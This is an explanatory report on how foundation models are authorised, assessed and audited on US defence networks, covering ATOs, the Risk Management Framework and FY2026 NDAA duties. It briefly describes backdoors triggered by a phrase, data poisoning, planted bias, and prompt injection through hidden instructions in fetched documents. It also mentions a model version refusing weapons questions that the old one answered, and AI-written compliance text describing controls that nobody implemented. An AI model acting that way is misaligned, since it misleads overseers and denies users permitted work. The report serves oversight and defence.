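# Interpretability and auditability requirements for foundation models in government and defence

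## Foundation models on government networks and what is asked of them

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The US military now offers such models to its whole workforce and runs some of them on classified networks. Two terms recur in the rules and research about these models. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. Auditability is how far an outsider with the right access can reconstruct and check what a system did and how its makers built it.

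Suppose an intelligence analyst on a classified network gives a model forty reports about a port and asks for a one-page summary. According to the summary, two sources saw missile parts come ashore. Only one source did, and the second report repeated the first. An officer acts on the summary, and weeks later a reviewer has to find out what went wrong.

The case is invented, but it resembles work described in the press. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report from October 2026, officials frequently used AI in Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, when compiling one-page briefs for their superiors. The claim comes from one source, who had watched a demonstration by Palantir, the company that operates Maven, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

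The reviewer would want to know which model and version wrote the summary, and whether anyone had approved that model for that network and that material. They would also want to see the analyst's question, the forty reports and any standing instructions that the platform adds without showing them to the user, and to know whether the software dropped some of the reports because they were too long. Finally, they would want to know why the model counted one sighting as two, and whether it would do the same tomorrow with reports about another port.

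Even the name of the model a system uses can be hard to establish. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) covers the department's move away from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, after a contract dispute. In it, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is quoted telling reporters on September 10 that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said the department was using Claude, including in Maven, until the week before the BBC's October report. Michael and these sources may have meant different things by the move. A reviewer could not settle the matter from interviews and would need the system's own records.

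### Why nobody can check a model line by line

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. An automated training process sets the weights, rather than a person. It starts with random values and adjusts all of them in small steps so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Later rounds train the model to follow instructions, using sample answers and ratings of answers.

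When the analyst presses enter, the program cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the model's layers, of which a large model has dozens. In simplified form each layer computes

h′ = h + f(h, W)

where h is what enters the layer, W is the layer's weights, and f is a fixed recipe of multiplications, additions and a few non-linear steps. Part of the recipe mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, which is how a phrase in the fourth report can affect a sentence in the summary. After the last layer the program computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. It usually picks with some randomness, so the same request can produce two different summaries.

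The intermediate values h are the activations. Weights stay the same across requests until the developer retrains or replaces the model, but activations exist only during a request, and the host normally discards them. To see them weeks later, a reviewer has to run the same input through the same weights again, which is possible only if someone kept both.

The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the platform's standing instructions and any documents the software fetched. A tool call is output in a fixed format that the surrounding software then carries out, such as a database search or a message to another system. A model becomes an agent when software lets it make a series of tool calls, each depending on the result of the last. A reviewer then has to account for the model's actions as well as its text. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate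 Policy* reports that Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said his team worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division to build an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

Reviewers can check ordinary software because a person wrote each line for a reason. If a records system shows a secret file to someone without clearance, a programmer can find the line that compares the user's clearance with the file's marking and correct it. A language model has no line for "treat a repeated report as one report". How it handles repetition depends on a great many weights at once, and those weights also affect unrelated tasks. A model with 70 billion weights, which is not the largest size, fills about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a reviewer could not learn how it handles repeated reports by reading a printout of them. Testing helps, but there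 are far too many possible prompts to cover, and a good answer to one prompt is only weak evidence about a slightly different one. Reviewers can still check the conventional parts of the system, such as the login, the database and the filters, in the usual way.

How much a reviewer can learn from the model itself depends on access. Black-box access means the reviewer can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, so the reviewer can measure what happens inside the model while it writes the port summary, or alter something and run it again. An agency that rents a closed commercial model as a service will normally have only black-box access. Models with published weights allow white-box access, at least in principle.

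### Impact levels and air gaps

The US Defense Department (which the administration has called the Department of War since a 2025 executive order) grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, on a scale that has no level 1 or 3. The table's definitions of levels 2 to 6 come from *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security*, a guide by the consultancy Compass IT Compliance. Its description of level 7 comes from Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*.

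| Impact level | Data |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Public or non-critical mission information |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy restricts |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled unclassified information, mission-critical information and national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| IL7 | "Highly restricted data" |

The last row is vaguer than the others because outsiders can look up much of what approval for IL6 involves, but far less about IL7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described IL7 as "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes the department's cloud security requirements, leaves missions above Secret out of its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) and refers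 them to existing department policies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, points its defence customers to control baselines for levels 2, 4, 5 and 6.

The security controls behind the grade protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system, but a model on a secure system can still produce a false summary. Official announcements tend to conflate security with reliability. The Department of War's launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), cited the platform's IL5 certification and also claimed that grounding answers in Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable". The certification does not support that claim, and searching the web reduces some errors without ruling them out.

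Web search is unavailable on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or to any less trusted network. Air-gapping and impact level (IL), which is a grade for data, do not determine each other, although they often go together at the higher levels. Palmer (2025), a vice president at Google Public Sector, announced in May 2025 that Google's air-gapped appliance, a version of its cloud for isolated sites, had reached IL6. On an air-gapped network, the developer cannot monitor its model's behaviour or send it a correction over the internet.

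### Deployment from 2024 to late 2026

The US government and military began using Anthropic's models in 2024, according to the BBC, which describes Anthropic as the first advanced AI company with tools in agencies that do classified work. In late February 2026, xAI, the maker of Grok, became the second company approved for classified settings, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

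Unclassified use grew much faster. On December 9, 2025, the Department of War opened GenAI.mil, a platform for its military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini for Government as the only model. Two months later, the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than a million unique users and announced that ChatGPT would be added. By May 2026 the count was over 1.3 million, but it includes anyone who has ever used the platform, so it is a poor guide to how many people rely on it.

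The classified agreements date from May 1, 2026. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that would deploy AI at both IL6 and IL7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department did not say when the models would be available, and a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts. Michael said the same day that the suppliers included open-source ones, which he called a new effort for the department. If "open-source" means the weights are published, the department could examine the models' internals without asking the developer, which could matter a good deal to auditors.

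On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that both had cleared IL5. The department's own news account, Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, presented the choice of three models as a chance to get a second and third opinion. The choice also means an unsigned paragraph in a planning document could now have come from any of the three. According to Michael's remarks in September, Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT were also available to Maven's users.

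It is unclear how much of this activity involves agents. The department claimed in May that users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil, but in September an unnamed official told Vincent that he or she could not build agents there or connect the platform to other software. The word "agent" probably covers anything from a saved set of instructions to a program that acts on other systems, and these need very different records.

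In early October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. On October 27, nearly six months after the eight agreements, Michael ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud services get onto classified networks, including whether several parts of the department could share a security authorisation, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. On November 13 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which supports Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) relayed Marine Corps guidance that "Super Intelligence" covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI and that the rules on security and responsible use had not changed.

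### Four demands, and who holds the evidence

The reviewer's questions about the port summary come down to four demands on the system.

In authorisation, a senior official decides whether a system may run on a given network with given data, and accepts the security risk in writing. The summary can still be wrong even if the official has done this properly, so the reviewer turns to records of who did what, when, and with which inputs and outputs. Good records would show that both reports went into the prompt and that the analyst sent the summary on without changes, but not why the model counted two sightings.

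Explaining an output means showing why the system gave it. Sometimes a pointer to the source documents is enough, as it would be in this case, since the reviewer could open both reports and see that one copies the other. But some outputs have no single source. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the software company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example at an industry event that MeriTalk covered. An AI system draws on maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness figures and deployment information to assess which units will run into trouble in the next 60 days. The assessment appears in none of the documents and may be more sensitive than any of them. Lee's company sells security products, so he has an interest in the problem, but the example is sound. A reviewer would need the system's reasoning as well as the references.

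Testing for hidden behaviour is meant to reveal what a model might do that has not yet appeared in ordinary use. If someone had trained a model to play down reports about one country, its authorisation would still be in order, its logs would show normal requests and fluent answers, and its summaries would cite real documents. A reviewer would have to search for the bias, using prompts designed to bring it out or tools that examine the model's internals.

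Several parties hold the evidence for all this. The developer has the weights and its own test results, and knows what went into training. The cloud host has the machines and their technical logs. The agency knows who asked what and which decision followed. Outside evaluators have only what the others let them see and their own findings. Google is both developer and host for some products. On Maven, Palantir's software sits between the model and the analyst, so Palantir is another company to ask for evidence.

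These responsibilities vary by contract. Under DISA's guide, an agency that buys a finished cloud application sets the policy for its use, and the provider secures everything from the hardware to the application. An agency that rents only the underlying computers has to secure the operating system and the applications. If the cloud runs on the department's own premises, the agency is also responsible for the hardware. A written service agreement must record who is responsible for what, and the reviewer of the port summary would benefit from reading it first.

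Keeping data inside the government limits the evidence available to the developer. OpenAI has stated that data from its GenAI.mil service stays in the government environment and that it will not train its public or commercial models on that data, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*. This protects secrets, but it also means that OpenAI may not learn of a faulty summary unless the agency reports it.

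Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentioned two outside evaluators that could test advanced models before release. One is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which OpenAI has suggested could host federal testing. The other is the National Security Agency, which runs a voluntary scheme under an executive order of June 2026. The agency is independent of the developers, but it belongs to the Defense Department, which is a customer for the models.

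## How a model is authorised to run on a defence network

No system may run on a US defence network until a senior official, the authorising official, signs an authorisation to operate (ATO) and becomes accountable for the security risk. The work before and after the signature follows the Risk Management Framework (RMF). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the framework for the federal government, and DoD (2022) adopted it in its instruction *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems*.

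### The seven steps

The table shows how the tool that wrote the port summary goes through the framework. The system owner is the official responsible for building and running the system.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Draw the authorisation boundary, the line around the hardware, software and data that one ATO covers; list the kinds of information inside it | Authorising official draws the boundary; system owner lists the information |
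| Categorise | Rate the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do | System owner; authorising official approves |
| Select | Choose security controls, adapt them to the tool and plan the monitoring | System owner; authorising official approves |
| Implement | Put the controls in place and record departures from the plan | System owner |
| Assess | Test whether the controls work and report weaknesses | An assessor whom the authorising official selects |
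| Authorise | Weigh the remaining risk and decide | Authorising official |
| Monitor | Report changes, retest controls and respond to new risks | System owner, assessor and authorising official |

A control is a safeguard, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins. *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that NIST's catalogue holds over 1,000 controls and that most military systems need several hundred (Carroll, 2026).

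The authorising official bases the decision on a package containing the security plan, the assessment report and a list of unresolved weaknesses, then signs a decision document that completes the package. The decision can be a full authorisation to operate (ATO), an ATO with conditions, a temporary permission to test, or a refusal. Only government personnel can sign, and they cannot delegate the decision. If the system's risk is high or very high, the chief information officer of the service or agency must first record whether they agree. The authorising official can revoke the ATO at any time.

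The plan of action and milestones lists the system's weaknesses and how the owner will fix each one. Suppose a scan finds a critical flaw in the program that opens the analyst's documents. Administrators fix the flaw, and engineers then retest the model in case the fix has affected it. If nobody can fix the flaw before deployment, the official can refuse to authorise the system, or can justify deploying the system and record the risk in the plan. A system that has not gone through every step or lacks evidence should get only an ATO with conditions, such as use by only one unit for six months.

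Writing a risk into the plan does not reduce it, and an official can accept a lot of risk this way. In some cases, the official may even accept leaving an AI system unmonitored, with a written justification in the plan and an exception to policy.

### An authorisation for the host, an assessment for the model

The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) adapts the framework to AI. Its second version is dated July 14, 2025. Binding policy requires every system to be authorised, but the guide is mostly advice, and each part of the department can decide how to follow it. The guide's central rule is that "AI models do not need an ATO, but the actual system infrastructure layer does."

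The infrastructure layer, which hosts the model, consists of the servers or cloud service, the operating system and the security monitoring. The department treats the model as a component of that system. Under the 2022 instruction, components do not need their own ATO but must go through a shorter procedure called Assess Only. A cybersecurity team assesses the model and adds the evidence to the host's package, which an assessor reviews before it goes to the authorising official. The department keeps the detailed procedure on a website that requires a government smart card or similar credentials, so outsiders cannot easily tell how demanding it is.

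The rule makes sense on security grounds. A file of weights cannot open a document or reach a network by itself. The host determines which reports the model receives, who sees the output and which tool calls go through. A separate ATO for every model would also mean reassessing several hundred controls, many of which concern the host, each time a vendor released a new version. The argument is weaker for agents, because the same permissions on the host carry more risk if a new model uses them more freely.

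The evidence that joins the host's package should include:

- The model's source, meaning who supplied it and how the department acquired it.
- Its training background. For a closed commercial model, the department will mostly depend on the vendor's account.
- Scan results. Vulnerability scanners compare installed software with lists of known flaws, and integrity checks confirm that nobody has altered the files.
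- Test results, from cybersecurity tests and from wider testing of how well the model does its job.
- A software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a list of the components in a piece of software. For a language model it would cover the code libraries that load and run the weights, but would reveal nothing about what the model had learned.
- Purchase documents and records of changes.

Much of the guide seems to be written for models built in-house. It describes a model as "an algorithm and data set" and makes the department's own data scientists responsible for preparing the data and retesting the result. This fits poorly with a closed model that an agency rents from a vendor. The guide sets no general standard for how much evidence is enough, so the authorising official decides.

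According to the guide, authorising officials are not responsible for model performance, but they should consider performance results when making their decisions. The guide sets no performance standards and refers readers to the department's Responsible AI Toolkit and to the rules for particular uses.

There is a reasonable case for this division of labour, because an authorising official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, as Carroll reports, and whether a summary is good enough depends on what an officer will do with it. But the ATO is the only approval every system needs. If the summarising tool counts one sighting as two in 5% of its summaries, the official can sign with that figure in the package without breaking any rule. The ATO would not show whether anybody had judged 5% acceptable for port reports. Congress has separately required the department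 to build a framework for assessing AI models.

### Replacing the model inside an authorised system

Suppose the tool has been running on a Secret network for a year with a valid ATO, and the vendor replaces the model with a newer version. The login, the document database and the servers stay the same.

The team first has to move the new files onto the network, which takes extra steps if the network is air-gapped. It then repeats the vulnerability and code scans, which DoD's guide calls for whenever a model is added to a system, and checks that the files match those the vendor released. It takes the new version through Assess Only and adds the model's source, training background, scans and test results to the package. The guide also recommends controls for testing and documenting changes and for retaining previous configurations. If the agency has kept the old version, it can revert to it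 when the new one performs badly, and a reviewer can rerun the port summary on the model that produced it.

Most of the host's controls, such as the locks on the server room, do not need a fresh assessment when the model's weights change. The annual review already covers them.

Under the guide, adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation. The system should get one if its "risk posture" changes, and the authorising official makes the final decision. The official only considers changes that somebody reports, so in practice the decision begins at a lower level. DoD's 2022 instruction refers to the restricted website for what counts as a significant modification. Carroll argues that the term has no precise definition, which leaves program managers with two bad options. They can install an update and defend it afterwards as minor, or hold it back for months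 until the official's staff have time to review it. Her example is hypothetical, though based on practitioners' accounts, so it explains why a manager might install an update first but not how many do. If the vendor hosts the model, the agency may not know that the version has changed unless the contract requires the vendor to report it.

A vulnerability scan could come back clean in all of these cases:

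- The new version is worse at noticing that one report copies another.
- It drops words such as "possibly" when it shortens a source.
- It refuses questions about weapons that the old version answered.
- It follows instructions that an adversary has hidden in a fetched document, where the old version ignored them.
- As an agent, it runs wider searches or sends more messages with the same permissions.
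- It contains a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in the input.

Scanners examine the software around the weights, and some also look for malicious code inside model files. But a sound version of a model and a faulty one may be files of the same size and format with different weights, and there is no list of harmful weights to check them against. An integrity check would not catch a fault that was already there when the vendor released the files. In its table of threats, the guide includes attackers who poison training data to plant a backdoor, and warns that the result "may not be easily detectable".

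Hidden instructions, excessive tool use and backdoors are security problems, so finding one should lead to a new authorisation decision. Miscounting and lost caveats are performance problems, and they probably would not count as a change in risk posture. Integrity is one of the three things the framework protects, but in security law it means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. A model that misreads two intact reports and summarises them falsely has not modified or destroyed either report.

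Tests of the model's behaviour could catch these changes, provided that the testers think of them and run enough cases. If the new version miscounts a fraction p of repeated reports, and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests on repeated reports all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, testers who run 50 tests have about a 61% chance of missing the fault. They would need about 300 tests to bring that chance below 5%. If the test set contained no repeated reports, they would not find the fault however many tests they ran.

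### Reusing somebody else's authorisation

One authorising official can accept another's security assessments instead of ordering new ones. The department calls this reciprocity and has a policy of encouraging it.

Reusing an assessment works best for cloud services. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses an unclassified cloud service once and lets many agencies reuse the result. In the Defense Department, a FedRAMP authorisation counts as approval for Impact Level 2 (IL2). With extra defence controls (FedRAMP+), the service can hold data at IL4, and higher levels have further requirements. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) can build on the FedRAMP authorisation by issuing a provisional authorisation for the service, which the official responsible for a mission can use as the basis for an authorization to operate (ATO).

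A provisional authorisation covers the provider's service, but somebody still has to authorise its use for the mission. Carroll reports that program managers and contractors commonly mistake a provisional authorisation, or another program's ATO, for blanket permission. An ATO covers a combination of people, procedures and technology, so the same software currently needs a separate ATO for a different mission. Clearing a model for IL5 therefore does not authorise every system built around it.

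For AI, the guide calls for reviewing the earlier test results, purchase documents and development process against the new use. This seems right for language models, because a model that answers questions about leave policy well may still be poor at comparing intelligence reports. Evidence about the first task is only weakly relevant to the second.

Carroll describes reciprocity, in which one official reuses another's assessment, as largely failing in practice. Officials want different controls and different paperwork for similar systems. They cannot search one another's records for an assessment to reuse, and if they find one, its owner has to approve access by hand. They also have little to gain from relying on a colleague's judgement. The department's Information Security Risk Management Committee can accept a risk on behalf of the whole enterprise, after which the receiving organisation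 cannot refuse to deploy the system. This helps with systems everybody uses, but the process is probably too heavy for a tool that two units want to share.

Sensitive compartmented information, which typically includes raw intelligence, falls under a separate chain of authority under the Director of National Intelligence. A military tool that handles it needs an intelligence community ATO as well. Carroll expects more such cases as the military feeds raw intelligence into AI systems.

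An ordinary authorisation to operate (ATO) is based on the system as it was on the day of the assessment, but can last up to three years. Continuous authorisation is meant to solve this problem. In 2018 Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit, obtained approval for its way of building and testing software, so that it could release updates without a new authorisation for each. Criteria that the Department of Defense published in 2024 require continuous monitoring of security controls, active cyber defence and the use of DevSecOps, which means releasing software in small steps with security testing built in. A program generally still needs an initial ATO.

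In July 2025 the department had not yet settled the criteria for continuous authorisation of AI systems. Continuous authorisation does not fit models well, because automated tests of code will pass a model that miscounts sources after its weights are updated. For the summarising tool, it would also need automated tests of the summaries and agreed limits for withdrawing a version that fails them.

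### Slow checks, and whether to keep them

Carroll complains that the process is slow and duplicative and often fails to find the real risks. Her evidence on speed is thin because she searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on how long authorisations take and found none. This lack of data is part of her complaint. The closest her brief comes to a measurement is a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, with timelines of up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to official websites.

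Much of the delay, on her account, comes before any assessment begins. A company new to defence has to find an authorising official with the right authority, and no accessible directory lists them. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen officials, with different forms and expectations. At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced a backlog of over a year. Some companies look for whichever official seems likely to demand the least, a practice known informally as "authorizing official shopping".

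Delay can also do harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because critical software fixes were waiting for an ATO. The claim comes from a podcast, and there is no specific incident in the quotation that a reader could check. But the mechanism is plausible and would apply to models too. A classified network might keep using a version that miscounts reports for months after the vendor had fixed the fault.

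Her criticism of assessment quality is a bigger problem for defenders of the present checks than for those who echo the call for speed. Assessment can mean anything from a telephone call to a physical audit of the system. Few assessors understand all three of the software, the threats and the mission, and AI makes the shortage worse. Officials with long queues tend to treat a complete and familiar-looking package as a sign of a careful program.

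AI tools have started to write parts of these packages. One practitioner told Carroll that AI now uses project records to describe how a system meets each control. Carroll wants the department to also adopt the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, a NIST format that lets software read and check compliance documents. This should save a lot of tedious work on facts that a machine can verify, such as software versions and scan results. Prose descriptions are riskier because a language model can write a convincing account of a control that nobody has implemented, and a reviewer who already judges packages by how they look is less likely to notice. Carroll acknowledges that automated output may be inaccurate and that people may trust it too readily.

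She would also replace most of the checklist. Once a system met a published set of critical controls, AI agents would attack it continuously to look for weaknesses, and other services would accept its ATO automatically, with exceptions for systems such as nuclear command and control. These agents might well discover that a hidden instruction in a document can hijack the summarising tool, but they would not discover that the tool miscounts reports unless somebody told them to check.

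The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, had gone further in January 2025, proposing to drop the compliance requirements before authorisation and make vendors pay if something went wrong. Carroll rejects this because a financial penalty cannot undo the compromise of sensitive data. An initial check is also worth keeping because, before deployment, the department can still make a contract depend on what the vendor discloses about training, and the first round of tests gives it results to compare with those of the next version.

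Most of the savings Carroll identifies would not require less evidence about models. A public list of authorising officials and a common set of forms would remove months of work that has nothing to do with security. Cutting the time a competent tester spends with the model would be a much worse way to save time.

### What has changed since the guide

In September 2025 the department unveiled the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the RMF, which it criticised for static checklists and manual processes (Breaking Defense, 2025). The new construct has five phases and emphasises automation, critical controls and continuous monitoring more than the RMF did. DoD's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches each phase to existing RMF steps, so the change is smaller than the announcement suggested. Design covers preparing, categorising and selecting, while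 build, test, onboard and operations correspond to implementing, assessing, authorising and monitoring. In August 2026 Carroll still described the RMF as the governing framework and considered it too early to judge the construct's effects.

Congress has put pressure on authorising officials through section 1521 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which, according to Carroll, provides for mandatory timelines, appeals against delay, written justifications and biannual reports to Congress. Officials previously had little reason to hurry, since they could be harmed by a breach but not by a delay. The new duties correct that imbalance, but they could also encourage an official to sign before the model tests are finished.

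The legal basis for requesting an SBOM has weakened. The tailoring guide bases its request on M-22-18, a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on software supply chains. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), issued by OMB's director on January 23, 2026, replaced the government-wide approach with one that makes each agency head responsible for the security of software and hardware. It also rescinded M-22-18 and its 2023 update (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). Agencies may still ask for SBOMs, SecurityWeek reported, and they must keep complete inventories of their software and hardware, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). The Defense Department can therefore still request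 an SBOM for each model, but it can no longer tell a vendor that objects that the White House requires one.

NIST has been developing control overlays for AI, which adapt its standard catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. Its August 2025 proposal covered generative AI, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and model developers. The overlays should fit easily into the Defense Department's process, since the tailoring guide already assigns controls from the same catalogue to hosts and models. They could help assessors judge threats such as hidden instructions more consistently, but they would not set an acceptable error rate for intelligence summaries because they are security controls.

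The UK Ministry of Defence used to have a specialist accreditor review each system's security and approve it for use. In 2023 it began moving to "Secure by Design", under which the people who own and deliver a capability manage its cyber risk from the first design until retirement. This avoids waiting for one official's approval and suits software that changes often. It also leaves more of the judgement to people who want the project to succeed, and a reviewer would have to check the project's own records to find out who accepted the risk of a new model version.

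## The duty to assess AI models and how far it is met

An authorising official can approve a summarising tool without deciding whether its summaries are accurate enough. Congress gave that decision to other officials in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Defense Department to write a standard framework for assessing AI models and to use it to assess every major AI system by January 1, 2028. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary told the department to adopt new models much faster. The department can probably assess its systems and speed up adoption, but only if somebody builds the tests first.

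### What the framework has to contain

A cross-functional team, with members from the services, the combatant commands and the department's technology and purchasing offices, has to write the framework. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) leads it. The framework must include:

- standards for how well models perform
- requirements for documenting how developers built them
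- procedures for testing them
- compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI
- methods of assessment, and time periods for validating models
- security requirements, including those of FedRAMP
- procedures for relying on another agency's assessment of a model

The team can add to this list. Performance standards are the biggest change, because the department's guide to authorising AI systems has none. Congress left the team to set the figures, such as how often a tool may miscount its sources. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so it could require very little for a model that answers questions about leave and much more for one that counts missile shipments.

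The list does not include interpretability. The ethical principles, one of which concerns traceability, could cover explanations of outputs, and the documentation requirements might reveal some of what a vendor knows about training. But the team could satisfy the act with a framework that uses only black-box tests.

The Secretary must also name "functional leads", organisations that know a field well enough to set assessment standards for it. The CDAO is the lead for business systems. An intelligence office would be a sensible lead for the port summary, since its staff know how analysts should treat a report that repeats another.

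### Which systems count as major

A system is "major" under the act if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It is integrated with, or materially affects, an information system that the government categorises as high-impact, or whose compromise would seriously harm operations, assets or people.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's own functions, such as human resources and administration.

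The third condition excludes almost nothing, so the first two mostly determine which systems count as major. GenAI.mil, with more than a million users, easily passes the user test. A summarising tool for 60 analysts at one headquarters fails it, even if grave decisions rest on its summaries. If 20 headquarters each ran such a tool on the same model, 1,200 people would depend on that model, but none of the tools would be major if the department counted each as a separate system. The number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a single error can do, though it gives a reasonable idea of how far a fault will spread.

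The first condition measures harm by what would happen if someone compromised the information system, so it does not count the harm a tool causes by summarising its sources incorrectly.

The act also exempts systems that the department uses only for research or testing and has not yet deployed, so the compulsory assessment applies to systems already in use. Congress told the team to write guidelines for evaluating models that the department is considering, and these could require tests before purchase. But section 1533 does not require a system to pass its assessment before deployment, and it does not specify what happens to a major system that fails. It also does not require a new assessment when a vendor replaces the model, though the "time periods for validating" models might address this if the team makes them short enough.

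### Security rules for models and for contractors

Two companion provisions deal with security. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address model tampering, data leaks, supply-chain attacks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. It must also contain standards for "governance, testing, auditing, and monitoring". Auditing here has the narrow purpose of protecting systems against corruption and unauthorised manipulation. An auditor who followed the provision closely would look for security breaches but might never check whether a model that has not been tampered with miscounts.

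The same section requires a review of the department's current practice. The resulting report to Congress must cover the risks of unauthorised AI software as well as authorised software, and identify gaps in existing protections.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a physical security and cybersecurity framework that applies to contractors. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned data, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting procedures. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The department must then write the requirements into its procurement rules so that they bind companies by contract.

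The definition of what contractors must protect is unusually wide, covering source code, weights, training methods, training data and the software used to evaluate a model. An auditor would want access to nearly all of these. But the section doesn't require contractors to give anyone access, and they could even cite security as a reason to refuse an outside evaluator.

In Section 1513, Congress also directed the Secretary to weigh the benefit of added security against the downside of slowing AI development and deployment.

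The act also bans AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Waivers are available for purposes such as research and evaluation. The ban depends on a model's origin, so good test results would not lift it. Another provision creates a task force on AI sandboxes, which are isolated environments for experiments and training. The assessment team could use these to test models without connecting them to a live network.

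### The deadlines

| Date | Duty | Section |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the cross-functional team | 1533 |
| June 16, 2026 | Put the AI security policy into effect | 1512 |
| June 16, 2026 | Update Congress on the contractor framework, which has no completion date of its own | 1513 |
| August 31, 2026 | Report to Congress on current AI security practice | 1512 |
| January 1, 2027 | Name the functional leads | 1533 |
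| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework | 1533 |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing major systems | 1533 |

The first four of these duties were due by mid-November 2026, but it is unclear whether the department had met any of them. The act requires the department to send updates and reports to congressional committees but not to publish them, so the department could have met a deadline without outsiders knowing. Congress may not learn of a missed deadline much sooner than outsiders do, because section 1533 requires the Secretary to give a briefing within 30 days of completing each step, and a delay in the step also delays the briefing.

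Some related work is public. In March 2026 the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an evaluation harness, which is software that runs a set of tests on a model and records the scores. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reported that the government wanted the harness to work with any vendor's model and to handle agents and adversarial tests. It also wanted methods for creating benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for unclassified, secret and top secret work. Vendors had to break each mission into measurable tasks with clear scoring rules, and to make the benchmarks hard to game. A performance standard for intelligence summaries would need something similar. A call for proposals is only a first step, and the project, called Mystic Depot, may not be part of the work on section 1533.

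*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on August 31. The security report was due the same day, but the guidance concerns software that people write with AI assistance, so it probably does not fulfil any of the duties in the table.

### The January 2026 memorandum

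Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued his AI strategy as a memorandum in January 2026, less than a month after the NDAA became law. He wants vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarised the strategy in its October 2026 review of the department, *Artificial Intelligence*. According to GAO, Hegseth set new timelines for development, called for metrics of how AI affects the mission and told every part of the department to become "AI first".

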